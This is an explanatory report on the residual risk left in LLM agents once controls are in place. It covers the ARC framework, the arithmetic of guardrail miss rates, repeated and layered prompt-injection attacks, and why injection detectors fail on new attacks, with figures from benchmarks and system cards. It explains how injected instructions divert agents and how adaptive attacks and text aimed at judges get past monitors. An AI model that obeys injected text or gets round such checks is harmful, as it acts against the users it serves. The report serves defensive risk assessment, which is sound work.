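# Residual risk in LLM agents after technical controls are applied

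## What residual risk is and how LLM agents are controlled

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses a tool, such as a web search or a payment system, reads the result, and chooses again until it has finished a task. Organisations that run agents add technical controls, which are measures built into the system to make a failure less likely or less harmful. Residual risk is the chance and size of the harm that remains once those controls are working.

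GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency, built one such agent to check facts. It takes a claim, searches the web and an internal knowledge base for evidence, and writes a verdict on whether the claim is true. It cannot edit or delete anything. *For AI Developers*, a GovTech Singapore guide that uses the agent as its worked example, adds filters for incoming web text and a preference for well-known domains. The guide says that a skilfully written web page could still get past these controls and take over the checking of a particular claim. The user would then receive a false verdict even though every control was switched on.

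### How an agent works

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists a model, written instructions that define its role, a memory, and tools among the parts that most agents share. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The fact-checker might search for a claim, find that two sources conflict, and search again in narrower terms. Nobody writes out this sequence in advance, which makes agents attractive but also means that testers cannot try every path before release.

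The harm an agent's bad choice can do depends heavily on its tools. IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides the steps for itself). At the cautious end, a coding agent can list the files in a folder but needs a person's approval to open one. At the other end, it can browse the web, write code and deploy the result on its own.

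The operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page all reach the model as text, and the model can mistake the web page's text for instructions it should follow. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in material the agent will read, to divert it from the user's task. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) rates the likelihood of this attack at five out of five for a hypothetical research agent that reads the web, because the attacker needs no access to the system and the attack has worked in several real cases. The paper has separate entries for instructions hidden in files and for on-screen instructions that reach an agent operating a computer by mouse and keyboard. Prompt injection usually makes a chatbot produce bad text, but it can make an agent take any action its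 tools allow, including a payment.

### The main kinds of control

Guardrails inspect text or actions and allow, flag or block them. Most are classifiers trained on examples to separate harmful content from harmless content. An input guardrail scans what goes into the agent, including web pages and files, for signs of prompt injection. An output guardrail checks what the agent produces and might remove personal data from an answer before the user sees it. Classifiers make mistakes, so a guardrail will let some attacks through and block some harmless material.

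Permissions work by fixed rule. An operator who does not want an agent to delete files can tell it not to or withhold the delete tool, but the instruction works only as long as the model obeys it. IMDA therefore prefers fixed rules, especially for riskier actions, but sees a place for model-based checks where a rule is hard to write, as with harmful content. In one of its case studies, the payroll agent of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, never sees salaries or bank details. The agent handles reference codes, while secure hardware does the calculations and blocks any transfer above a ceiling that the human resources director sets before each run. A wrong payment that stays under the ceiling and breaks no other rule would presumably still go through.

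A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run code without reaching other systems. It mainly limits the damage from a failure and does little to prevent one. Khoo and colleagues' research agent handles each request in its own container, so malicious code might end that request but could less easily harm the host machine. They rated the impact at two out of five.

Human approval requires a person to agree to an action before the agent takes it. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, can read files without asking but must ask before it edits them or runs a shell command (an instruction typed straight to the operating system). Permission to edit lasts until the end of the session, while permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command, although CodeBuddy asks again if the command varies in a suspicious way.

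Monitoring mostly works after the agent has acted. Logs record what the agent did, and alerts go off when it does something odd, such as repeatedly failing to call a tool. IMDA warns that agents act so fast that overseers may struggle to stop an unauthorised action before it causes harm. Much of monitoring's value is then in helping people work out what happened and prevent a repeat.

### What counts as residual risk

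*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. According to GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems*, a control lowers one or the other. For example, a guardrail makes a successful attack less likely, and a sandbox reduces the damage.

NIST's glossary describes inherent risk as the risk an organisation faces when its management has taken no direct action to alter the risk's severity. Residual risk is what remains after controls are applied, and the difference between the two is how much the controls have reduced the risk.

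Definitions of residual risk differ on which measures are assumed to be in place. NIST's entry for *residual risk* has three wordings. Two define it as the risk that remains after security measures or controls, and the third as what remains after "risk responses", a broader phrase that could include staff training as well as software. For agents, human approval is hard to classify. IMDA lists it as a control, and so does GovTech's catalogue of controls, but GovTech also recommends human oversight for dealing with the risk that technical controls leave behind. Two teams could run identical agents and report different residual risks because only one of them counted human approval as a control.

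Residual risk also depends on whose controls are counted. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's protective measures from the risk that remains after the user adds more. Tencent chooses CodeBuddy's default approvals, and a company that uses CodeBuddy can tighten or relax them for each project. The residual risk of a given deployment may therefore differ considerably from that of the product.

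Residual risk can include risks that nobody has identified, according to the international standard ISO Guide 73, as quoted in *Residual Risk*, a page in the business-continuity reference BCMpedia. A written list of residual risks covers only those someone has identified, so a short list may mean that the system is safe or that the assessment missed risks.

Residual risk, in the useful sense, is what remains after controls are installed, so the risk from a missing control is a different problem. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, launched with limited security controls and permissive default settings. If an attacker takes over a copy that nobody has hardened, the incident is poor evidence about how well access controls work, and the obvious remedy is to install some. Addressing the risk that remains after that requires a better control, a less powerful agent,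 or a decision to accept the risk. Some risks have no known effective control. GovTech allows these into its catalogue, and their residual risk is the same as their inherent risk.

Residual risk exists whether or not anyone has accepted it, and accepting it is a further step. ISO Guide 73 gives "retained risk" as a synonym for residual risk, which suggests that someone has already chosen to keep it. ISO's guidance on managing security risks, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, instead lists acceptance of the residual risk separately from the choice of controls.

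### The ARC Framework

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC), which the agency's Responsible AI team dates to July 2025, is a method organisations can use to work from a description of their agent to a judgement about what risk remains. It starts from capabilities, which are things the whole system can do, such as run code, search the web or move money. Khoo and colleagues, who designed it, argue against starting from a list of tools because many search products give an agent the same capability, a single tool can provide several, and new tools appear faster than anyone can write rules for them.

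The framework has four steps. A team first lists its system's capabilities. It then scores the impact and likelihood of the associated risks on five-point scales, and sets aside those below a threshold its organisation has chosen. Next, it adopts controls for the remaining risks, adapting the controls where necessary. Finally, it assesses the residual risk and adds more controls if that risk is too high.

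Behind the second and third steps stands a register of 46 risks. Eleven arise from an agent's components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), seven from the way the system is put together, and 28 from particular capabilities. Each risk should have a source, a way of failing and a resulting hazard. The register also pairs risks with recommended controls, at three levels:

- Level 0, or cardinal, controls are compulsory, and teams must adopt them as written. Against malicious websites these include an input guardrail, and a structured search interface in place of scraping raw pages.
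- Level 1, or standard, controls allow sensible adaptation. Giving priority to search results from verified domains is one.
- Level 2, or best practice, controls are for high-risk systems. A team might use a separate language model to extract the few fields an agent needs from an untrusted input and throw the rest away.

The number of risks that require controls depends heavily on the threshold a team sets. Khoo and colleagues' research agent faces 38 applicable risks, of which ten pass a threshold of three for impact and four for likelihood, and those ten require 17 controls. Their second hypothetical system, which builds web apps for people who cannot code, has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass, partly because its company set a lower threshold. Forty-eight is more than the register contains, so the example probably predates the current version. A risk below the threshold remains, but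 the team has decided not to require controls for it.

Teams have ready-made lists for the first three steps, and *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web tool that automates much of the matching. GovTech provides no standard template for the fourth step because, it says, the answer depends too much on the use case. It suggests that teams instead ask where harm could still occur and what the limits of their controls are. These questions are reasonable, but they leave teams with the least support for the hardest judgement. Khoo and colleagues also acknowledge that ARC has had no empirical evaluation yet, so it is unclear whether teams that follow it end up with safer agents.

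GovTech's paper names two common sources of residual risk. First, controls have weaknesses. For example, a guardrail that learned from past attacks can miss a new kind. Second, capabilities can interact to produce a composite risk that none of them carries alone. An agent that can both read private files and post to the web, for instance, can leak the files. GovTech's website adds human factors, including deception of staff, stolen credentials and configuration mistakes. It also adds context-specific risks in fields such as medicine, finance and law, where general-purpose controls may not cover what can go wrong.

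The longer list is better because a team that considered only the paper's two sources could easily miss risks that even a perfect guardrail would not address, such as an administrator handing over a password. The four sources can overlap, however. Misconfiguration often means that a control is not working, which is similar to the missing controls of an unhardened OpenClaw. The four sources also need different kinds of evidence. Attack experiments can show what a guardrail misses, but they are not much help in finding out whether tired reviewers still read approval requests or whether a medical answer would satisfy a doctor.

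### The fact-checker's scores

GovTech Singapore's fact-checker consists of six agents. One plans the work, one breaks a text into claims, one decides which claims are worth checking, one searches the web, one searches the internal knowledge base, and one weighs the evidence. GovTech scored 35 risks for this system by multiplying impact by likelihood, and six scored above the threshold of 3 × 3.

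| Risk | Impact × likelihood | Controls added |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safety training leaves the model open to prompt injection | 4 × 4 = 16 | Clean the inputs or restrict them to ordinary characters |
| Tools accept unchecked input that carries an injection | 4 × 5 = 20 | Enforce strict input formats; neutralise user text before it reaches a tool |
| The system invents facts | 4 × 4 = 16 | Ground answers in retrieved documents; warn users and let them check the source |
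| Malicious websites inject instructions | 4 × 5 = 20 | Guardrails; filtering of web text; structured search |
| The system relies on unreliable websites | 5 × 4 = 20 | Favour reputable domains; cross-check some claims |
| Malicious files or data inject instructions | 4 × 4 = 16 | Validate new data; guardrails; scan unknown files |

None of the other 29 risks scored more than 6, so the exact threshold made no difference here. Four of the six rows describe prompt injection arriving by different routes, and two of those share a guardrail. A new style of attack that gets past this guardrail could defeat part of the protection in both rows at once, and the separate scores do not reflect this.

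The starting scores are not purely inherent risk either. The team rated deletion of database files 1 × 1, the lowest possible score, because the system has read-only access. But read-only permission is itself a control, and the team had applied it before scoring the risks.

With the new controls in place, the team named three residual risks. The first is sophisticated prompt injection, and the response is to monitor the system's calls and outputs for anomalies. The second is cascading hallucination, in which a claim the system invents early on passes the later checks and comes to look well supported. In response, the team will collect user feedback and compare it with the system's internal reasoning. The third is source quality in specialised subjects, where the system may not be able to tell an authoritative source from an unreliable site. The team plans to begin with small pilots that subject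 experts check.

The team in the example never scores the risks again after adding the controls, so we can't tell how much risk the controls removed. Injection through websites started at a score of 20. Lowering its likelihood from 5 to 3 would reduce the score to 12, which is still above the threshold, while lowering it to 2 would reduce the score to 8 and take the risk off the list. The team concludes that sophisticated injection "remains a significant concern", which is consistent with either score.

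The wording also doesn't match the earlier scores very well. Mistakes that spread from one stage to the next scored only 6, and the team set that risk aside without assigning it a control. Yet the team later lists cascading hallucination, which is much the same failure but starts with invented facts, among the three risks that matter most. Of the three, only source quality is given anything like a level. The team calls it "high-likelihood", and had rated the likelihood of unreliable sources at four out of five before adding any controls.

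A second column of scores would have been easy to add, but it would have relied on the same kind of judgement as the first. Measuring how much risk a guardrail removes requires attacking the agent with and without it and counting the successful attacks in each case.

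## Estimating how much risk remains

To turn the results of such attack tests into an estimate of residual risk, a team also needs to know how often the agent runs into danger and how much harm follows when a control fails. The simplest formula multiplies the three:

expected harm = frequency × false-negative rate × severity

Frequency is the number of dangerous actions the agent would take in a given period without a guardrail. The false-negative rate is the share of those actions that the guardrail lets through. Severity is the average loss from an action that gets through.

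### Base rates

Suppose an agent attempts a million actions a month, 100 of them dangerous, and each dangerous action that gets through causes $5,000 of harm on average. Its guardrail misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, which are the rates for a real coding-agent guardrail described in a later section. So 17 dangerous actions get through each month, and the expected harm is $85,000 a month, compared with $500,000 with no guardrail.

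The guardrail also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. It stops 83 dangerous actions, so only 2% of its blocks are correct. This is mostly because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on harmless actions produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. If 10,000 of the million actions were dangerous, about 68% of the same guardrail's blocks would be correct.

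The base rate is the proportion of actions that are dangerous to begin with. It is often the number a team knows least about, and the team can't work it out just by counting blocked actions. If the false-positive rate were 0.41% instead of 0.40%, the guardrail would block another 100 harmless actions, more than all the dangerous ones it catches. Somebody has to read a sample of the blocked actions and estimate how many of the total were dangerous. If the estimate is 83, and the guardrail misses 17% of dangerous actions, there were about 100 to start with.

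The share of sessions in which a guardrail blocks something does not show how much risk it removes, because some blocks may be false positives. In auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user need not approve each one. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the payroll firm Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". It may well be, but a guardrail with a false-positive rate of 0.4% would also block something in about 10% of sessions if each session contained 26 harmless actions.

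The false-negative rate depends on which dangerous actions the testers chose. After some hardening, auto mode missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in another of Anthropic's tests. In the example above, these rates would mean 7 or 11 misses a month instead of 17. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

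Average severity can mislead too. Suppose that 90 of the 100 dangerous actions would cost $100 each and the other ten $50,000 each. Two guardrails that each miss 17 of these actions have the same false-negative rate, 17%. If one misses only $100 actions, it leaves an expected harm of $1,700, but if the other misses seven $100 actions and all ten $50,000 actions, it leaves $500,700. A team whose dangerous actions vary this much should estimate the harm separately for each type and add the results.

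### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. That attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, this comes to about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred.

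Real attack attempts are often not independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an attack success rate of 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would lead to 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred.

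These figures almost certainly come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that uses a fixed collection of attacks that had already worked on several models. ART is the only test in Anthropic's system card for the model (its public report on testing) with results for one, ten and a hundred attempts, and The Decoder also credits a Gray Swan benchmark. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the figures to Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, working on coding tasks. But the system card gives quite different results for Shade on coding, 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200, when the model reasons at length before it acts.

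The most likely reason for the shortfall at a hundred attempts is that some targets are much harder to compromise than others. If 37% of targets can never be compromised and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, the overall success rate is 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly what The Decoder reports. Other splits would fit too, and "never" is surely too strong, but no single value of p comes close. This is not very reassuring for an operator whose agent is among the weaker targets, because that agent would have a 54% chance of being compromised within ten attempts, and the operator may have no way of knowing that it is one of them.

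When targets differ but the attempts on each one are independent, putting the average p into the formula always overstates the average chance of a break-in. If the attacker learns from each failure, p rises from one attempt to the next, and the formula can understate that chance. Narisetty and colleagues argue that a defence with figures like these reduces incidents but doesn't put an upper limit on them. That seems right, since the figures don't imply one, although their description of a failure probability climbing "toward certainty" fits the formula better than it fits the data.

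Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows the clustering because it counts successes by both attempt and scenario. Shade made 200 attack attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Of the 2,800 attempts, 15 succeeded (0.54%). All 15 successes came in a single scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally weak, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one success.

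Newer models do much better on tests that count repeated attempts. Anthropic has retired the ART benchmark because its models had nearly perfect scores, and now reports results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with developers and government institutes. Like ART, IPI uses attacks that people had already collected. The table compares the independence formula with the Opus 4.5 figures and with IPI results from the July card and Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model.

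| Model | Benchmark | Success at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI, September 2026 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | IPI, September 2026 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

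The gap in the last row could be due to rounding alone. Rows from different benchmarks, or from different editions of the same benchmark, are also hard to compare. In July, attackers had a 2.0% chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts, and by September this had risen to 4.8%. In between, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic switched on classifiers that hand some requests to an older model. Anthropic found that the handovers did not weaken its models on this benchmark, so the new attacks and scenarios probably explain most of the rise.

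OpenAI's newest comparable figures are for single attempts. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the success rate of indirect prompt injections falls from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred at the lower rate would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injection, so attackers with other methods may succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that the earlier 3.77% is not the probability of a breach in production. That probability also depends on how many attacks arrive and what the agent has permission to do.

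Operators have some control over k, the number of attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. If a guardrail misses 17% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, an agent that keeps trying has a 43% chance of getting one through within three tries and a 98% chance within twenty. A cap of three is clearly worth having, but it doesn't limit an attacker who spreads the attempts across many victims. In Anthropic's example, one email is sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker can expect one victim, whether or not the attempts are independent.

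### Several layers

Many teams respond to a guardrail's misses by adding another guardrail. If each misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, an attack gets past both 1% of the time. But the second guardrail only helps with attacks that the first one missed, and these may be unusually hard to spot. The general formula is

combined miss rate = first guardrail's miss rate × second guardrail's miss rate on what the first missed

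Suppose two guardrails each miss 10% of attacks when tested alone. If the second misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, the combined miss rate is 10% × 60% = 6%. The second guardrail then removes 40% of the remaining risk, whereas a team that assumed the two fail independently would expect it to remove 90%. In the worst case, both guardrails miss exactly the same attacks, and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

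A team can measure the overlap by running both guardrails on the same attacks, but it needs many attacks. Out of a thousand, only about a hundred would get past the first guardrail and be useful for judging the second.

Anthropic's September card allows a rough check of how much the overlap matters. Many of the company's products use probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. We can treat the model's own resistance as one layer and the probes as another. In attacks on coding tasks, a strengthened version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts without the probes and 18.21% with them, so about a fifth of the attacks that could beat the model also got past the probes. Claude Sonnet 5 was more resistant in this test, with success rates of 19.47% without the probes and 15.76% with them, so about four-fifths got past. Someone who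 assumed that the probes would work as well on Sonnet 5 as on Opus 5 would have predicted 3.9%, a quarter of the measured rate. Attacks subtle enough to beat the more resistant model may also be harder for probes to detect.

Auto mode combines the probes with the classifier that checks outgoing actions, and in its July card Anthropic says that the two layers "fail independently". The probes check what comes in and the classifier checks what goes out, which makes independence more plausible but doesn't establish it, since a well-disguised attack might get past both. Anthropic's browser tests compare the agent with both layers off and both on, which shows how well the layers work together but not how much their failures overlap.

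A control can also make a different risk worse. Anthropic has classifiers that look for dangerous hacking requests and pass them from Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In coding tests with the original version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Multiplying miss rates would not reveal this problem, because every factor is at most one and so adding a layer never raises the estimated risk.

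### When no attack succeeds

As attack success rates fall, more tests end without a single success. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

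The true rate for Claude could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the 720 attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^720. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.4%, the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the test would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

But a tester probably learns less from ten runs of one scenario than from single runs of ten different scenarios. A model that resists an attack once is likely to resist it again, as the clustered failures of Opus 5 suggest. If all ten runs of each scenario had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%.

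The right figure is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians commonly adjust for correlation between runs of the same scenario by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + 9r, where r is the correlation and 9 is the number of runs after the first. If we assume r is 0.5, the attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the upper bound is 2.3%. If we also assume that an agent meets 1,000 such attacks a month, the lower of the two extreme bounds would allow up to about four successes a month, and the higher would allow up to about 40.

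The test supports the view that Claude Code as a whole resists these attacks, but it is weaker evidence about auto mode itself. With no additional safeguards, Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about half the time. Much of the resistance evidently comes from the models, so the test could show little about what auto mode added.

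Both bounds assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test, which were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. Neither bound covers attacks designed against the system an operator runs. A better attacker can succeed far more often. In the September coding tests, without probes, the original version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts, and the strengthened version succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Running the original attacks more often would have made the 2.68% estimate more precise, but would not have revealed how often the strengthened version could succeed. In the same card, Anthropic also reports one success in 1,100 attempts against Fable 5 with auto mode on, in a separate browser test.

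An earlier result of zero successful attacks did not carry over to the next model. In late 2025, Shade failed to break Opus 4.5 in any computer-use scenario when the model used extended reasoning, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. Anthropic then said it would develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that in a February 2026 test of graphical interfaces, the next model, Opus 4.6, had an attack success rate of 78.6% within 200 attempts, again without safeguards. The new model may have been easier to attack, but a stronger attacker could account for much of the difference.

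## Why guardrails built on past attacks miss new ones

A model that resists one version of an attacker, such as Shade, can fall to a stronger one. The argument that guardrails are open to the same kind of surprise has three premises:

1. A guardrail learns what an attack looks like from a sample of past attacks.
2. It judges a text by its features, and in a prompt injection the attacker writes the text.
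3. The attacker can change those features and still get the agent to do the same thing.

If all three hold, success against known attacks doesn't carry over to new ones.

How well a trained classifier detects attacks depends heavily on how varied its training examples are. Public collections of prompt injections are fairly narrow. *SoK* (2026), which sorts injection techniques into classes, finds that 77% of the attack templates in its curated collection draw on only one or two classes. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine ways in which injections differ and finds that most of the nine benchmarks it examines cover a small part of that range. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that a benchmark's average attack success rate cannot reveal a weakness to a technique the benchmark leaves out.

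Attackers also control the signals that many other defences rely on, according to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some defences put markers around untrusted text or remind the model of its task afterwards. Others compare the agent's behaviour with a second, hidden run, or train the model to ignore text that resembles known injections. The paper argues that these defences all respond to how the text looks or what it makes the model do, without checking whether the agent's next action follows from what the user asked for.

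An attacker may not be able to change a text's features and keep its effect, because wording that looks less like an instruction to a guardrail may also look less like one to the agent. However, Chang and colleagues note that the same instruction can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another, depending on what the user wants and what the system's policies allow. For example, a real supplier and a fraudster could send identically worded requests to pay an invoice, and a guardrail that checks only the wording could not tell them apart.

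The argument doesn't prove that any particular guardrail will fail, because a guardrail might learn something that nearly all attacks share. Researchers can test whether it has by looking for the effects of distribution shift, a difference between the data a guardrail learned from and the data it receives in use, which can occur even when nobody is trying to beat the guardrail. They can also use an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises after seeing how the defence behaves. A static attack, which is fixed in advance without seeing the defence, can test for the effects of shift but not of adaptation.

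### Text from a new source

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied distribution shift with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its own rules) and plainly harmful requests. The harmless ones include emails from the energy company Enron. Fomin trained simple classifiers to tell malicious texts from harmless ones using a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

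Researchers usually train a classifier on part of every dataset and test it on the rest. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train it on all the datasets except one, test it on that one, and repeat the process until each dataset has been left out once. This is closer to how a guardrail is used, since real attackers don't draw their texts from the developer's collection.

Fomin compares the two tests by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 with datasets left out. The classifiers therefore scored the harmless text higher in about 9% of pairs, instead of 0.4%. With three other models, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.17.

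Accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by between 1 and 25 percentage points on the six with official test sets. This measure avoids a problem with Fomin's pooled results, which combine scores from a different classifier for each left-out dataset. Those scores may not be on quite the same scale, which may explain part of the pooled fall. The failures are also hard to predict. When a dataset of injections against tool-using agents was left out of training, the classifier using Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections and the one using Qwen-3.5-2B, a smaller model, caught none.

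One possible explanation is that the classifiers learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Eleven of the datasets are each either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label their texts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. When Fomin trained a classifier to name the source dataset, it was right 96.6% of the time with one representation of the activations and 89.1% with the representation that the main attack classifiers used. A classifier could score very well by learning that anything laid out like an Enron email is harmless, but it would then miss malicious emails with the same layout.

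Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.001, apparently because other features could replace them. The gap was also large, at 12.5 points, on datasets that mix malicious and harmless texts. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training data, changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so the gap remains hard to close.

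Released detectors can make opposite errors on the same data. In Fomin's tests, a detector from ProtectAI flagged 4.2% of harmless texts but caught only 8% of injections hidden in outside material. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of malicious texts but flagged 82.4% of the harmless ones.

### Confident misses

Operators usually set a detector's threshold once, on whatever data they have, and then leave it alone. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) imitated this with three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Each detector scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an attack. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector blocked 1% of the harmless texts in an ordinary collection of prompts, and then kept it fixed. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed.

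| Attacks | ProtectAI | Prompt-Guard-2 (larger) | Prompt-Guard-2 (smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, from the collection that set the threshold | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Planted instructions that change what the model does | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 1% of one kind of attack and 69% of another. If a team faced the second kind but used the first figure in the expected-harm formula, it would underestimate its risk by a factor of 69. The change in attack type is only part of the problem, because all three detectors missed more than half of the attacks in the collection used to set their thresholds.

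The missed attacks also had scores very close to zero. If we read one minus the score as the detector's confidence that a text is harmless, average confidence on the missed attacks was at least 99% wherever there were enough misses to measure it. The method guaranteed at least 97%, because a missed attack has to score below the threshold and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. But the average score of the missed attacks was two to thirty times lower than the threshold, so sending borderline cases to a person for review would probably not catch many of them.

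Calibration error, a common check on detector scores, can hide this. It measures how far scores are from the actual frequency of attacks. If a detector gives 100 texts a score of 0.2, about 20 should be attacks. On the documents with planted scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an average calibration error of only 0.062, but the error was 0.907 on the attacks alone.

A detector can miss every attack and still have a low average error if attacks are rare. Biswas's test had 60 of these attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that gave every document a score of 0 would have an error of 1 on the attacks and 0 on the harmless documents, so its average error would be only 60 ÷ 838, or about 0.07. If one text in 10,000 were an attack, the average would be 0.0001. Biswas proves that *m* confidently missed attacks among *N* texts can add at most *m/N* to the average error.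 The real detector blocked 78% of these attacks with its threshold of 0.004, but anyone who read its scores as probabilities would be badly misled.

Many of the missed attacks worked. Biswas tried the planted instructions on two small open models, and 41% succeeded on one and 43% on the other. The ProtectAI detector and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model missed between 53% and 68% of the successful attacks. Missed attacks were about as likely to work as caught ones, so the misses were not concentrated among weak attacks.

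The detectors seem to react more to harmful content than to the presence of a planted instruction. All three gave harmlessly worded instructions inside documents an average score of 0.07 or less. This gap is serious for agents because an instruction to send a file to the wrong person may contain nothing offensive.

Changing the threshold would not fix these detectors, because their scores for attacks and harmless documents overlap too much. When Biswas reset the thresholds using the harmless documents themselves, again allowing 1% false positives, the detectors missed between 68% and 100% of the planted attacks. A general-purpose language model acting as a judge ranked the texts far better, with an AUC of 0.91 on the planted instructions that change a model's behaviour. It missed 80.5% of them at its frozen threshold, but a lower threshold would help. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt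 Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, likewise found that the best detector changes with the test setting and that good ranking does not ensure good blocking at a fixed threshold.

If a judge follows instructions, attackers can also give it instructions. In another of Biswas's tests, text addressed to the judge raised its miss rate from 71% to 81%. The same text made the ProtectAI detector and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 catch more attacks, probably because it contained the kind of wording they react to.

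### False alarms on harmless text

False positives limit how far an operator can lower a threshold to catch more attacks, and they too can rise sharply when the data changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three detectors and tested them on 872 harmless prompts, drawn from public collections, that mention subjects such as security or system instructions. On ordinary test data, the best detector had an F1 score of 0.988, which is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of blocks that are correct. It blocked 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts but 31% of the security-related ones.

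Shire and Kim then looked for a threshold that would keep F1 at 0.95 or higher and block at most 10% of these harmless prompts. They found none for any of the three detectors in any of five training runs. At the required F1, the lowest false-positive rates averaged between 23% and 28%. Most of the blocked harmless prompts were not borderline cases. In one run, the best detector scored about a third of a wider set of difficult harmless prompts at 0.9 or higher.

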